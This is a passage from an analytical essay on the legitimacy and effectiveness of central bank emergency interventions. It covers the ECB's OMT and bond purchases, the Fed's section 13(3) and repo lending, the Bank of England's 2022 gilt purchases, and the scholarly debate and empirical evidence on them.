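### Breaking the law openly

In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), the legal scholar Oren Gross defends something like Peel's approach as a matter of principle. Under his extra-legal measures model, officials who believe that only an illegal act can prevent a catastrophe may commit it, but they must openly admit what they have done. The public then decides, directly or through its representatives, whether to ratify the act or punish it. Ratification might be a law granting immunity, or the re-election of a president who campaigned on the decision. Punishment could mean prosecution, a civil suit, impeachment or a forced resignation.

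Gross thinks this protects the law better than the usual practice of stretching a statute until it seems to permit what officials want. A stretched reading stays available after the crisis. Until 1973, Israeli governments issued emergency regulations sparingly and mainly for security, but they then began issuing them almost routinely in labour disputes and monetary matters. If officials admit that they broke a rule, the rule keeps its meaning, and the next government that wants to break it has to take the same risk.

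John Locke had an earlier version of this idea. He held that a ruler may act against the letter of the law for the public good. Locke assumed that the people had accepted such acts in advance, and he left them little remedy except revolution if the ruler abused the power. Gross instead wants explicit approval of each particular act afterwards. He separates what will avert the disaster from whether doing it was wrong, so an official may make the right practical choice and still owe the public an account or the victims compensation. Gross counts on officials' uncertainty about being forgiven to discourage unnecessary illegal acts.

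Gross wrote about wars, rebellions and terrorism, and explicitly excluded economic crises. His model is harder to apply to central banks because, while an official's doubt about whether the public will approve may be a useful restraint, investors share that doubt. If Draghi had said in London that the ECB would break the treaty and await the voters' judgement, his promise might well have failed. The British letters avoided this problem because ministers promised the indemnity beforehand and could probably deliver it. That gave merchants the certainty they needed, but it also removed most of the risk that Gross relies on to restrain officials. Nobody could have made such a promise for the ECB, since no single parliament could change the treaty.

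His model offers some help where Tucker is stuck. A central banker who could not get open approval might act, disclose it as soon as disclosure was safe, and accept whatever followed. Tucker would probably still object, since he holds that a central bank should not exceed its powers during an emergency. A grateful public may also forgive a reckless act that happened to succeed. But the official would at least expect to be judged. The officials of 2008 and 2012 mostly claimed that they had acted within the law, so nobody asked the public to ratify or punish an illegal act. Trichet had been out of office for three years by the time Irish voters could read his letter to their finance minister.

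## The view that success does not repair the damage to democracy

Even if Draghi's promise saved the euro and harmed nobody, Jonathan White could still count it as a loss for democracy. In *Politics of Last Resort* (2019), he describes a way of governing in which leaders depart from normal procedure and say events have left them no choice. Democracy depends on people being able to choose between policies and oppose the ones they dislike. Both become difficult once leaders present a decision as necessary, because anyone who objects seems to be asking for a disaster.

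A good result doesn't remove this problem and may add to it, because a successful rescue becomes the model for the next crisis, whereas a failed one usually leads to an inquiry. White also worries that politicians with worse aims could imitate it by declaring emergencies of their own. The EU is especially exposed because nobody there formally declares an emergency or ends one. Finance ministers, central bankers and IMF officials settled much of the euro crisis in informal meetings, and voters could hardly tell whom to blame or when normal rules would return.

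On this view, the ECB may have been right to save the euro from collapse, but the rescue still did damage to democracy that somebody has to repair afterwards.

### Three reasons to trust the ECB

Before the crisis, even scholars who thought the EU undemocratic often said little about its central bank. Högenauer and Howarth trace this confidence in the bank to political scientists such as Giandomenico Majone and Andrew Moravcsik, and find that it rested on the beliefs that elected governments had given the ECB a clear mandate, that its decisions did not visibly move money from one group to another, and that few voters cared about them. Högenauer and Howarth argue that the ECB's crisis policies undermined all three beliefs.

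The OMT blurred the mandate, and the ECB's loans to banks undermined the second belief. In December 2011 and February 2012, the ECB lent banks about €1 trillion for three years at roughly 1 percent interest. A Spanish bank that borrowed €100 million and bought Spanish government bonds paying 5 percent would earn €4 million a year as long as Spain kept paying. The loans made it cheaper for governments to borrow, but they also gave banks an easy profit and tied them more closely to their governments' debt. Later, very low interest rates hurt German savings banks and life insurers that had guaranteed their customers a fixed return. Draghi replied that the law required him to bring inflation back to target and that the banks' difficulties were the German government's responsibility.

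By then voters and politicians had started to care. Members of the European Parliament sent the ECB 149 written questions between 2009 and 2014, and another 195 in the next year and a half. In April 2016 Wolfgang Schäuble, Germany's finance minister, blamed the ECB's policies for much of the rise of the far-right Alternative for Germany.

Fontan holds that the ECB's independence can be justified only if its powers are narrow. His most telling example is the dispute over Greek debt. In October 2010 Angela Merkel and the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, proposed that private investors should bear some of the losses when a euro country needed rescuing. The ECB opposed this and threatened to stop accepting Greek government bonds as collateral, which would have brought down the Greek banks. By Fontan's account, it won two concessions. Governments agreed to impose losses on investors only in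 Greece's case, and the ECB's own Greek bonds kept their full value. Unelected officials had therefore helped decide whether investors, Greek citizens or taxpayers elsewhere would bear the losses.

The ECB reasonably feared that a Greek default would spread panic to other countries. Its critics also cannot demand a central bank whose decisions create no winners or losers, since every change in interest rates creates some, as Högenauer and Howarth accept. Letting Spain default would have created a great many. But the Greek case involved a direct choice about who should pay, and elected leaders were ready to make it.

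Some of Högenauer and Howarth's evidence is about perception. They argue that German fears of inflation damaged the ECB's legitimacy even though inflation soon fell below target. That explains why people stopped accepting the ECB's power, but it is weaker evidence that the ECB no longer deserved that power.

### An institution that lives by its results

*The Politics of Monetary Union and the Democratic Legitimacy of the ECB* (Diessner, 2023) argues that the ECB relied on results for its legitimacy for as long as it could, and so did little to shore it up in other ways. Its first president, Wim Duisenberg, half-jokingly promised members of the European Parliament, "I will fully inform you after the event." At that time the result that mattered was stable prices. When the euro was in danger, the ECB reinterpreted its mandate to include keeping the currency together.

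That success did not satisfy people for long. Unemployment stayed high, and then inflation fell too low, so the ECB was missing its original target too. Critics in northern Europe thought it was doing too much, and those in the south thought too little. The ECB only then put serious effort into procedure, for example by publishing accounts of its meetings and holding events to hear from the public. Diessner doubts that this will be enough, since the European Parliament still cannot reward or punish the ECB. In March 2020 Draghi's successor, Christine Lagarde, returned to the earlier approach and said there were "no limits" to the ECB's commitment to the euro.

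Diessner's account shows a weakness in judging the ECB by its results, because the ECB had a large say in which results counted and changed the measure mid-crisis. Ingrid Hjertaker and Bent Sofus Tranøy, in *The ECB: Output legitimacy and dominance as uneasy bedfellows*, agree that the events of 2012 restored the bank's reputation for results. But they argue that the bank kept using its power in an informal and arbitrary way, which now calls that reputation into question.

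### Gaining power by using it

Under the property law doctrine of adverse possession, a person who openly occupies someone else's land for long enough without permission can become its owner. Menand (2021), in *The Federal Reserve and the Crisis of 2020*, describes the Fed as having acquired some of its powers through "agency adverse possession", in which an agency gains authority by continually exercising it without the permission of Congress. American law does not let agencies acquire powers this way, but an agency can keep a power in practice if nobody takes it away.

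Menand's main example is the repo, the kind of short-term loan that Bear Stearns depended on. The Federal Reserve Act lets the Fed buy and sell government bonds "in the open market". Menand argues that a repo with a securities dealer is a loan, not a purchase in the open market, and that loans to firms that are not banks should follow stricter rules.

The practice began in 1917 to avoid a wartime tax on the notes that banks signed when they borrowed from the Fed. Congress removed the tax problem a year later, and the Fed's Board suggested that the regional Reserve Banks stop. Some carried on, and the New York Fed began lending to Wall Street dealers in this way. In 1923 the Board's own lawyer concluded that these agreements were "entirely ultra vires", meaning beyond the Reserve Banks' legal powers. The Reserve Banks resisted, and in 1925 the Board accepted a reworded contract. Congress learned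 of the loans in 1926 and neither approved nor banned them.

The Fed revived repo lending on a large scale in the 1950s. Another of its lawyers now cited three decades of practice, which the Board had reported to Congress, as a reason to think the loans were legal. In 1957 Congressman Wright Patman said they were illegal, and the Fed's chairman asked Congress to clarify the law, but it never did. In 2020 the Fed lent more than $1 trillion to dealers and foreign central banks in less than a month, mostly without following the rules for emergency loans. A year later it made its repo lending to both groups permanent.

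The Fed can fairly reply that Congress knew about the loans for a century and could have stopped them at any time. Menand accepts that Congress knew. But outsiders can't tell whether legislators do nothing because they approve, expect the courts to step in, or would rather avoid the subject.

The critics' accounts, put together, describe a process with five steps:

1. A central bank ends a panic by using a power in a way that legislators never clearly approved.
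2. Investors and politicians come to expect the same help in the next panic.
3. Legislators feel less pressure to prepare a response of their own.
4. The next crisis comes, no other institution is ready, and the central bank would do great harm by refusing to act.
5. It acts again and cites the first rescue as a precedent. The text of its mandate hasn't changed, but the mandate is wider in practice.

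The third step matters most. Suppose setting up its own rescue fund would do a government 10 units of political harm, and there is a one-in-ten chance of a crisis that would do it 200. The expected harm without a fund is 20, so the fund is worth having. But if ministers expect the central bank to prevent nine-tenths of the damage, the expected harm falls to 2, and they no longer bother with the fund. When the crisis comes, the central bank is the only institution that can act, partly because everyone assumed that it would. Menand similarly argues that every task the Fed takes on relieves political pressure on Congress that might otherwise have produced a law.

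### Did the emergency powers recede?

If the critics are right, emergency powers should outlast emergencies and tend to grow. The record since 2012 is mixed.

| Measure | Size | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| ECB: OMT, September 2012 | No limit set in advance | Never used, still available |
| ECB: quantitative easing, January 2015 | €60 billion a month, with €1.1 trillion planned at first | Net purchases paused at the end of 2018, resumed in November 2019 and ended in July 2022 |
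| ECB: pandemic programme, March 2020 | €750 billion, raised to €1.85 trillion by December | Net purchases ended in March 2022 |
| ECB: Transmission Protection Instrument, July 2022 | No limit set in advance | Never used, still available |
| Fed: thirteen facilities under section 13(3), 2020 | Up to $500 billion from Congress to support lending | All had stopped new lending by the end of July 2021 |
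| Bank of England: purchases of government bonds, September 2022 | £19.3 billion, out of a possible £65 billion | Purchases ended after 13 working days, and the Bank had sold all the bonds by January 2023 |

The ECB is the critics' strongest example. Its first plan for quantitative easing (QE) was about five times as large as the Securities Markets Programme of 2010 to 2012. QE did not require countries to enter a rescue programme, as the OMT did, but the ECB spread its purchases across countries roughly by size and generally limited itself to a third of any government's bonds. It relaxed both safeguards during the pandemic. Çınar reports in *The Monetary Interregnum* that some scholars regard the pandemic programme as open monetary financing. The EU's Court of Justice had approved the OMT and QE, although Germany's constitutional court objected to the QE ruling. The Court of Justice never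 examined the pandemic programme.

The Transmission Protection Instrument lets the ECB buy the bonds of a country whose borrowing costs rise for reasons the ECB considers unwarranted. Unlike the OMT, it does not require the other euro governments to approve a programme for that country first. The ECB's Governing Council decides for itself whether a government's policies are sound enough, taking account of the EU's budget rules and other institutions' assessments.

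Defenders of the ECB can reasonably reply that the stated purpose of QE was to raise inflation that was too low across the euro area, which is much closer to the ECB's main task than rescuing Spain was. The ECB also stopped once inflation was no longer too low. In July 2022 it raised interest rates for the first time in eleven years, and it kept raising them although this made borrowing more expensive for indebted governments. The Bundesbank had feared that governments would come to depend on the ECB's help and that the ECB could not withdraw it. By 2022 the ECB held nearly €5 trillion of bonds under the two programmes, but it has since let its holdings shrink. It still claims the power to make such purchases, however, and Çınar notes that it officially keeps these tools in its toolkit.

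The American record is more favourable to emergency lending, at least under section 13(3). Since 2010 the law had allowed the Fed to use that section only for "providing liquidity to the financial system". In 2020 the Fed used it to support loans to cities, charities and ordinary companies. Menand counts sixteen temporary facilities, including three for repos and for currency loans to foreign central banks, and finds that fifteen conflicted with at least one existing law. In March, Congress gave the Treasury up to $500 billion to back such lending, which in his view made nearly all the section 13(3) lending legal. He complains that Congress did this without saying it was changing the earlier rule, so voters could not easily see who had decided to turn the Fed into a lender to businesses.

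In November 2020 Treasury secretary Steven Mnuchin refused to extend most of the facilities for businesses and cities beyond the end of the year. Congress then took back the unused money and restricted the Treasury's ability to fund similar facilities again. The Fed had put only about $40 billion into businesses, charities and cities, which made these programmes easier to close. Its repo facilities and its currency loans to the largest foreign central banks did not need the Treasury's approval or money from Congress, and they are now permanent.

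These events also count against the idea that legislatures stay idle when they expect the central bank to help. Congress passed a $2 trillion relief law within weeks of the pandemic's arrival, and in July 2020 EU governments agreed to borrow €750 billion together for a recovery fund, which they had refused to do in the euro crisis. Menand could answer that Congress still used the Fed for work it did not want to do openly.

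### Thirteen days in the gilt market

In September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them, and the price of its bonds, known as gilts, fell sharply. Many pension funds had invested in gilts with borrowed money. Suppose a fund had bought gilts worth 100 with 60 of borrowed money and 40 of its own. If prices fell by a fifth, the gilts would be worth 80, and only 20 of that would be the fund's own money. To restore the original ratio of debt to its own money, the fund would have to sell gilts worth 30 and repay half its loan. When many funds did this at once, prices fell further and forced more sales.

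On 28 September the Bank of England offered to buy up to £5 billion of long-term gilts a day until 14 October, and it stuck to that date. On 11 October its governor, Andrew Bailey, warned the funds that they had "three days left" to reduce their risks. The Treasury had agreed to cover any losses, and the Bank justified the purchases as protecting financial stability rather than as monetary policy.

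This case shows that a central bank can intervene massively and leave on time. The deadline put pressure on the pension funds to sort out their finances and on the government, which soon abandoned most of the tax cuts. But conditions were unusually favourable. The panic was caused by a policy announcement, which ministers could reverse, unlike a pandemic or Italy's debts. Even a prompt exit did not keep the Bank out of politics, since Liz Truss, who lost her job as prime minister over the episode, has blamed it for her fall.

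The Bank did open a standing facility in January 2025 to lend to pension funds and insurers if the gilt market seizes up again. It published the terms beforehand, as Tucker would want. In OMFIF's *Building the bridge between authorities*, Biagio Bossone, an adviser to central banks, goes further and argues for a public agreement between central banks and finance ministries on when joint emergency action may start and when it must end.

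The emergency measures that ended most cleanly in these cases had a fixed end date or needed an elected official's approval. That fits the critics' argument quite well, although the sample is small and the programmes that closed were also the smaller ones.

### Acceptance or surrender

Schmidt and White interpret the ECB's lasting powers in opposite ways. Schmidt counts their normalisation as a success because it shows that the ECB persuaded people. European leaders attacked bond purchases in 2010 and had mostly stopped objecting by 2020, which suggests they had come to see the purchases as a proper part of the ECB's job. Many constitutional practices started as improvisations that people later accepted.

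White sees normalisation as the harm itself. People may stop objecting to a power because they approve of it, or because they can no longer imagine doing without it. Banks, pension funds and governments have arranged their finances around years of ECB support, and withdrawing it suddenly could cause the crisis it was meant to prevent. Their agreement to it is therefore weak evidence that they approve.

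Part of the dispute is about which sense of legitimacy matters, since Schmidt's evidence is mostly about acceptance and White asks whether the power is rightly held. Asking whether anyone had a realistic chance to refuse might help to separate acceptance from surrender. The US Congress had that chance in December 2020 and used it to cut back the emergency lending. Euro governments had much less of a chance, because limiting the ECB's powers would have required a treaty amendment, which any one of them could have blocked. Schmidt's interpretation is more persuasive for QE, which Europeans debated openly for years, than for the Transmission Protection Instrument, which the ECB created for itself and has never had to defend in use.

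### Did the rescues provoke the attacks on independence?

In September 2025 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made similar criticisms of the Fed. In an essay for the magazine *The International Economy*, he compared its policies since 2008 to dangerous laboratory experiments on viruses. He argued that its bond purchases had enriched people who already owned shares and houses, and that it had taken on work that belongs to elected officials. He thought this overreach endangered the Fed's independence. He called for an independent review of the whole institution and wanted QE used only in true emergencies and in coordination with the rest of the government. Kevin Warsh, who became the Fed's chair in May 2026, had made a similar case in a speech the year before.

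Bessent's essay appeared within weeks of Donald Trump's attempt to fire Lisa Cook. The Supreme Court let Cook stay in June 2026, ruling that Trump had not given her a proper chance to answer the allegations. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the government's position would turn her legal protection "into little more than at-will employment", according to AP's *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now* (2026). The Court did not decide whether there was cause to dismiss her, and said Trump could try again with proper notice.

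He did so in October. The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed's Cook with fresh White House inquiry* reports that he ordered a closed hearing at the White House and set up a committee to investigate her, made up of his chief economic adviser and two other people he chose for senior posts. On 17 November Cook's lawyers said that she would not attend the hearing, by then scheduled for December, and called the committee a façade for a decision already made. The Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) adds that officials had threatened to proceed without her and to hold her absence against her. She was still in office, and her lawsuit was continuing in a lower court.

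The claim that the Fed's crisis policies provoked this campaign is only partly convincing. Trump says he objects to the Fed's refusal to lower interest rates, and in 2019 he publicly urged it to do more QE. Cook joined the Fed in 2022, after the emergency lending had ended. Presidents pressed the Fed for lower rates long before 2008, as Richard Nixon did ahead of the 1972 election. Trump has also dismissed the heads of agencies that had no bond-buying programs, and the Supreme Court upheld those dismissals while protecting the Fed. If crisis policies were the main cause, one would expect the Fed to have fared worse than those agencies.

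The crisis policies gave the Fed's opponents better arguments. A Treasury secretary who says that unelected officials made the rich richer has a much stronger public case than a president who wants cheaper credit before an election. Diessner sees a similar danger for the ECB. Because it took responsibility for saving the euro, it may be blamed for economic failures it has little power to prevent.

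Cook and Roberts defend the Fed's independence on different grounds. Cook says the mortgage allegations were a pretext to punish her for refusing to "bow to political pressure", as Khaleej Times' *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's unprecedented bid to fire Fed's Cook* (2026) reports. Roberts pointed out that the central banks the United States had before the Fed were also independent of the president. Neither argument addresses Menand's complaint that the Fed took powers from Congress. Dismissing governors wouldn't address it either, because it would give the president more influence over the creation of money without returning any powers to Congress.

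Wilkins concedes more to the critics. She says that independence is "not a technocratic blank cheque" and that emergency tools need a public rationale, an exit plan and an outside review afterwards. In her view, purchases meant to calm a market should be temporary, and a central bank that wants to keep buying to stimulate the economy should make a separate case for it. The Bank of England followed most of this advice in 2022. But a central bank can usually change an exit plan it wrote itself. In 2020, by contrast, the Fed needed the Treasury secretary's consent to keep its business lending open, and he refused.

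## Did the interventions work, and for whom?

Spain's borrowing costs fell after Draghi's speech in London, and withdrawals from American money market funds slowed after the Fed began lending against their assets. Neither fact proves that the central bank caused the improvement, because panics sometimes end on their own and governments were acting at the same time. Anyone who defends the interventions by their results needs an estimate of what would have happened without them.

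### Measuring the effect of a speech

Economists usually estimate the effect of an announcement with an event study, which looks only at prices in the days around the news. Suppose a bond's yield, the annual return a buyer earns at its current price, normally moves by a tenth of a percentage point a day but falls by a full point on the day of a speech. A country's debts and growth prospects hardly change in a day, so if no other big news arrived, the speech probably caused most of the fall.

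Altavilla, Giannone and Lenza (2014), in *The Financial and Macroeconomic Effects of OMT Announcements*, applied this method to three dates in 2012: Draghi's speech on 26 July, his press conference on 2 August and the publication of the OMT's terms on 6 September. They worked in four steps:

1. They collected daily changes in the yields on German, French, Italian and Spanish government bonds from January 2007 to February 2013.
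2. They marked each announcement day and the day after it, because a nervous market with few trades can react slowly.
3. For 151 kinds of economic release, they subtracted what forecasters had expected from the published figure. Investors have already allowed for the expected part, so only the surprise should move prices.
4. They estimated how yields respond to such surprises and removed that part. They attributed the rest of the movement on the marked days to the OMT.

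By this measure, the announcements lowered two-year yields by 1.75 percentage points in Italy and 2.09 in Spain. Ten-year yields fell less than half as much, which makes sense because the ECB planned to buy mainly bonds with up to three years left to maturity. German and French two-year yields barely moved. Two of the three authors worked at the ECB, but three economists at American universities, Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Vissing-Jorgensen (2017, *ECB Policies Involving Government Bond Purchases*), also found falls of around two percentage points in Italy and Spain.

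Such an estimate can be too low, because investors may expect an announcement before it comes. Suppose the OMT would cut a yield by 3 percentage points in all, and investors already thought there was a 40 percent chance of it. The yield would have fallen by 1.2 points beforehand, and the event study would measure only the remaining 1.8.

An event study can also make a programme look successful even if its effect fades. Krishnamurthy and colleagues estimate that the two announcements of the ECB's earlier bond-buying programme, in May 2010 and August 2011, cut Italian and Spanish two-year yields by around two percentage points. Yet both countries' yields peaked at around 7 percent in autumn 2011. The yield on a Greek bond due in 2013 fell by about nine percentage points in the two days around the first announcement, and Greece defaulted less than two years later. Judged by these short windows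 alone, the earlier programme did about as well as the OMT, even though it failed to end the panic. The long calm after September 2012 is better evidence for the OMT, but no event study can show how much of that calm the ECB caused.

Not every intervention had a detectable effect by this method. The ECB's three-year loans to banks, worth about €1 trillion, had no statistically significant overall effect on yields in any of the five crisis countries, but there was so much other news that December that a real effect could have been missed.

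### Which fears the ECB calmed

Krishnamurthy and colleagues then asked why yields had fallen. Investors might have worried less about default, or less about a country leaving the euro. A third possibility is that segmentation had eased. Segmentation means that too few investors are able or willing to buy a country's bonds, so the bonds sell for less than their risks justify.

To separate the fear of default, the risk of a euro exit and market segmentation, the economists compared bonds that carried different risks. Suppose an Italian government bond in euros pays 5 percentage points more than a safe investment, while a similar Italian bond in dollars, issued under foreign law, pays 2.5 points more. No Italian law could turn the dollar debt into lira, so the 2.5 points measure the fear of default. A euro exit would also turn debts that Italian companies owe under Italian law into lira. If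 investors appear to want 0.5 points for that risk, judging by the bonds of a very safe company, segmentation accounts for the remaining 2. The economists repeated this around each announcement to see which part had shrunk.

Across Italy, Spain and Portugal, reduced market segmentation accounted for 50 percent of the fall in yields under the ECB's two bond programmes, lower default risk for 37 percent, and less fear of leaving the euro for 13 percent. In Italy, that fear played almost no part.

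This is awkward for the ECB, because Draghi had defended the OMT mainly as a way to calm fears that the euro would break up. niepelt.ch's *ECB Bond Purchases* notes that many people saw the interventions as disguised fiscal policy, which the euro's rules would not cover. If yields fell because investors expected German taxpayers to pay Italy's debts, that criticism has some merit.

The ECB's defenders can reasonably reply that a shortage of buyers is close to the "dysfunctional" markets the ECB had promised in 2010 to repair. They can also reply that some of the fear of default was probably self-fulfilling, though the study cannot measure how much. The estimates of the risk of leaving the euro also rely on a few companies, such as the Italian energy firm ENI. The results suggest that the ECB's official explanation was incomplete, but they don't show that the ECB broke the treaty.

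### From bond yields to growth and jobs

Share prices across the euro area rose by about 13 percent over the three OMT announcements. Shares outside the financial sector rose by about 12 percent, so investors expected benefits well beyond the banks that owned government bonds. Krishnamurthy and colleagues estimated the total gains in shares and bonds from both bond programmes at about €955 billion. They excluded gains on the one-third of bonds held by banks to avoid counting them twice.

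They weigh this gain against a cost to taxpayers in the creditor countries of at most €275 billion. That figure assumes that government bonds rose only because investors expected those taxpayers to cover a default. If bonds rose only because the ECB ended a self-fulfilling panic, the cost was zero. The figure excludes any extra debt that governments might take on later because borrowing is cheaper. It is also a poor measure of fairness, since a German taxpayer who owns no shares carried some of the risk and received little of the gain.

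The effect on the wider economy is less certain. Altavilla and colleagues used a statistical model of the four largest euro economies to compare a forecast without the OMT with one in which Italian and Spanish two-year yields stayed about two points lower for three years. After three years, output in the second forecast was about 1.5 percent higher in Italy and 2 percent higher in Spain. For each country, they estimated a chance of around 80 percent that the effect was positive. These estimates depend on the assumption that yields would otherwise have stayed high for all three years.

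The economic recovery was weak. In November 2014 Draghi admitted that the improvements in finance "have not transferred fully into the economic sphere". Acharya, Eisert and colleagues, in *Whatever It Takes*, trace part of the problem to the way the OMT helped banks. It raised the price of government bonds, which made banks that held many of them richer. In the five crisis countries, banks' own capital grew by about 8 percent on average, compared with roughly 1 percent elsewhere. But some banks had started out so weak that they were still short of capital.

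A weak bank has a reason to keep lending to borrowers who can't repay. Suppose it has capital of 4 and has lent 10 to a firm that can no longer pay the interest. If the firm fails and the bank gets back only half, the loss of 5 wipes the bank out. If the bank instead lends the firm another 1 at a low rate, the firm can pay its interest for a while, and the bank reports no loss. Economists call this zombie lending. Acharya and colleagues counted a loan as a zombie loan when a struggling firm paid a lower interest rate than the safest companies in Europe, and about 8 percent of the loans in their sample after the OMT were zombie loans. Well-capitalised banks instead lent more to healthy firms.

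By 2016 around 15 percent of the zombie firms had defaulted, twice the rate of the others. In industries with an average increase in zombie firms, healthy firms' employment growth was an estimated 5.5 percentage points lower than it would have been without the increase. Some of that gap may have another cause, since an industry in serious trouble tends to have both more failing firms and less hiring.

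Acharya and colleagues think the OMT "probably averted an even fiercer economic downturn", and that forcing weak banks to raise capital or close would have produced a better recovery. In 2012 that was mostly a job for national governments, so the ECB's success depended on elected politicians finishing the work.

### What the Fed's lending achieved

Each of the Fed's facilities supported certain assets and excluded similar ones, which makes their effects easier to study. After Lehman failed, money market funds had to sell commercial paper to repay departing investors. One facility, the AMLF, lent banks the full price of any commercial paper they bought from the funds that was backed by loans or other assets. If the paper lost its value, the Fed took the loss.

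Withdrawals from the funds slowed, but the Treasury had announced its guarantee of money market funds on the same day as the AMLF, so we can learn little about either measure from the total. *How effective were the Federal Reserve emergency liquidity facilities?* (Duygan-Bump, Parkinson and colleagues, 2010) therefore compared funds that owned a lot of eligible paper with funds that owned little. Suppose weekly withdrawals fell from 10 percent to 2 percent in the first group and from 8 percent to 5 percent in the second. Both groups had the Treasury's guarantee, so the extra improvement of 5 percentage points probably came from the AMLF. Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate.

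The researchers found that withdrawals slowed more at funds with more eligible paper, and that interest rates on eligible paper fell relative to similar paper that the Fed would not accept. All five authors worked for the Federal Reserve, but the comparison is sensible. It may understate the benefit, because calming some funds probably reassured investors in the rest.

The evidence on a second facility, the TALF, is more mixed. The TALF lent investors money for three to five years to buy new securities backed by car loans, student loans and other debts. Sean Campbell and three colleagues at the Fed's Board found in 2011 that it narrowed the gap between safe interest rates and the rates on some kinds of these securities, but had little effect on the prices of the securities it financed. They concluded that it had improved the market generally without subsidising individual securities. The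 Treasury had imagined a programme of $1 trillion, but lending peaked at $48 billion.

The Congressional Research Service gives these figures for the five broad facilities that borrowers used:

| Facility | Main beneficiaries | Peak lending | Income | Could the Fed claim a shortfall from the borrower? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term Securities Lending Facility | Securities dealers | $235.5 billion | $0.8 billion | Yes |
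| Primary Dealer Credit Facility | Securities dealers | $146.6 billion | $0.6 billion | Yes |
| AMLF | Money market funds | $152.1 billion | $0.5 billion | No |
| Commercial Paper Funding Facility | Companies that issue commercial paper | $348.2 billion | $6.1 billion | No |
| TALF | Issuers of securities backed by consumer and business loans | $48.2 billion | $1.6 billion, plus $0.7 billion for the Treasury | No |

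No borrower defaulted under these facilities. The Fed made more than $30 billion on all its lending under section 13(3), including the rescues of single firms, and over half of that came from AIG.

### Why a profit is weak evidence of a fair price

A lender can make money on a bad bet, so these profits don't prove that taxpayers got a good deal, though defenders often cite them as proof. Suppose the Fed lends 100 at 3 percent to a firm that has a nine-in-ten chance of repaying in full, and recovers 60 if the firm fails. On average it gets back 98.7 (0.9 × 103 + 0.1 × 60), so it has charged too little, yet it will report a profit nine times in ten. It would have to charge about 4.4 percent just to break even on average. A private lender would want more than that, because the loan would fail in the middle of a depression, when a loss would hurt most.

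In 2010 the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what policies cost for Congress, valued the Fed's loans on their terms at the time they were made. It estimated that borrowers had received a subsidy of about $21 billion compared with what a private investor would have charged for the same risk. The subsidy was modest relative to the sums involved, but it means the Fed was not fully paid for the risk it took, even though it ended up doing well.

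Also in the Fed's defense, its loans could end the panic that made them risky, so it had a better chance of being repaid than any private lender. Letting the panic run would have cost taxpayers money too, through lost tax revenue and higher unemployment. The Congressional Research Service adds that critics were often wrong to accuse the Fed of charging less than the market rate. It usually charged more, although its own interest rate cuts had pulled market rates down. Bargains were most likely in the AMLF and the TALF, where the Fed had to offer banks and investors a profit to get them to take part.

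### Who gained and who paid

Payments to banks such as Goldman Sachs, Société Générale and Deutsche Bank, which had bought protection on mortgage securities from AIG, caused some of the greatest anger. In November 2008 a company set up by the New York Fed bought the securities, which had a face value of about $62 billion. The banks received about $27 billion from that company and kept about $35 billion that AIG had already given them, so they recovered the full face value.

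The New York Fed had asked several of the banks to accept less. UBS offered to give up 2 percent if the others did the same, but they refused, and the New York Fed dropped the idea. Its officials argued that they could hardly threaten the banks with an AIG bankruptcy two months after rescuing AIG to prevent one. They were right that their position was weak, but the rescue had made it so. The company that bought the securities later sold them at a profit. The public lost nothing on the purchase, and the banks still avoided the losses they would probably have suffered if AIG had failed.

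The outcome was similar at Bear Stearns, where shareholders received $10 a share for stock that had traded above $150 a year earlier, while lenders lost nothing.

In Europe, bondholders and banks gained at once, but workers in the debtor countries waited much longer to benefit. Unemployment in Spain peaked at around 26 percent in 2013 and was still about 20 percent in 2016. Schmidt counts the long slump in southern Europe as evidence that European governments' policy of combining rescue loans with austerity failed by its own standards. Much of that harm came from the rescue programmes and the ECB's letters rather than from the OMT, which no country ever used. Without the OMT, Spain would probably have had to cut its spending faster.

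### Did the rescues encourage recklessness?

Cochrane's complaint that investors lend carelessly because they expect a rescue describes what economists call moral hazard. Some evidence for it comes from 2008, when many investors seem to have assumed that the Fed would rescue Lehman as it had rescued Bear Stearns, and panicked when it did not. Money market funds are another possible example. In March 2020 investors rushed out of them again, and the Fed created a facility much like the AMLF. Anadu, Cipriani and colleagues find in *The Money Market Mutual Fund Liquidity Facility* that it helped stop the run, and that funds with larger withdrawals used it more. The 2008 rescue had not made the funds safe enough to manage without another one twelve years later. This doesn't prove that the first rescue made anyone careless, because a pandemic would have frightened investors in any case.

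Some evidence points the other way. The Fed had not lent to a securities firm under section 13(3) in the decades before 2008, so the expectation of such loans can hardly explain why these firms relied so heavily on overnight borrowing. They may have hoped for another kind of help, since the New York Fed had arranged a private rescue of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998. Congress's audit office reported in 2014 that the largest American banks had borrowed more cheaply than smaller ones during the crisis, but in most of its models this advantage shrank or reversed afterwards. By then Congress had banned loans to single failing firms.

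Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed during the crisis, compared abolishing emergency lending to closing the fire department to encourage fire safety. He preferred a stricter fire code, meaning tighter regulation. The comparison works well for commercial banks, which the Fed supervises, but less well for the dealers and funds the Fed rescued in 2008, because it had no general power to supervise them.

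European governments could become careless too, as the Bundesbank had warned, but investors still reacted to their borrowing. When a new Italian government planned larger deficits in 2018, the gap between Italian and German ten-year yields rose to about three percentage points, although the OMT was still available. This may be because a government had to accept a rescue programme before the ECB would buy its bonds. Acharya and colleagues argue that the bad incentives arose among banks after the OMT was announced, when some had money to lend but too little capital to admit their losses. The announcement gave banks little reason to become weak beforehand, because a bank gained from owning government bonds whether or not it was weak.

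### Did success win people over?

Only about a third of EU citizens trusted the ECB in 2013, the year after the OMT had calmed the bond markets, down from roughly half before the crisis, according to the Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey. This suggests that good results do not replace consent. Trust in the EU followed a similar path from a slightly higher start. Schmidt reports that it fell from 57 percent before the crisis to a low of 31 percent and had recovered only to 43 percent by 2019, though those answers cover everything the EU did, including austerity.

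Michael Ehrmann, Michel Soudan and Livio Stracca, three economists at the ECB, attributed most of the early part of this decline to the worsening economy, a wider loss of trust in European institutions and the troubles of the banks, which the public associated with the ECB. If they are right, most people were unhappy about the economy, which the OMT did little to change quickly, and few were judging the ECB's mandate.

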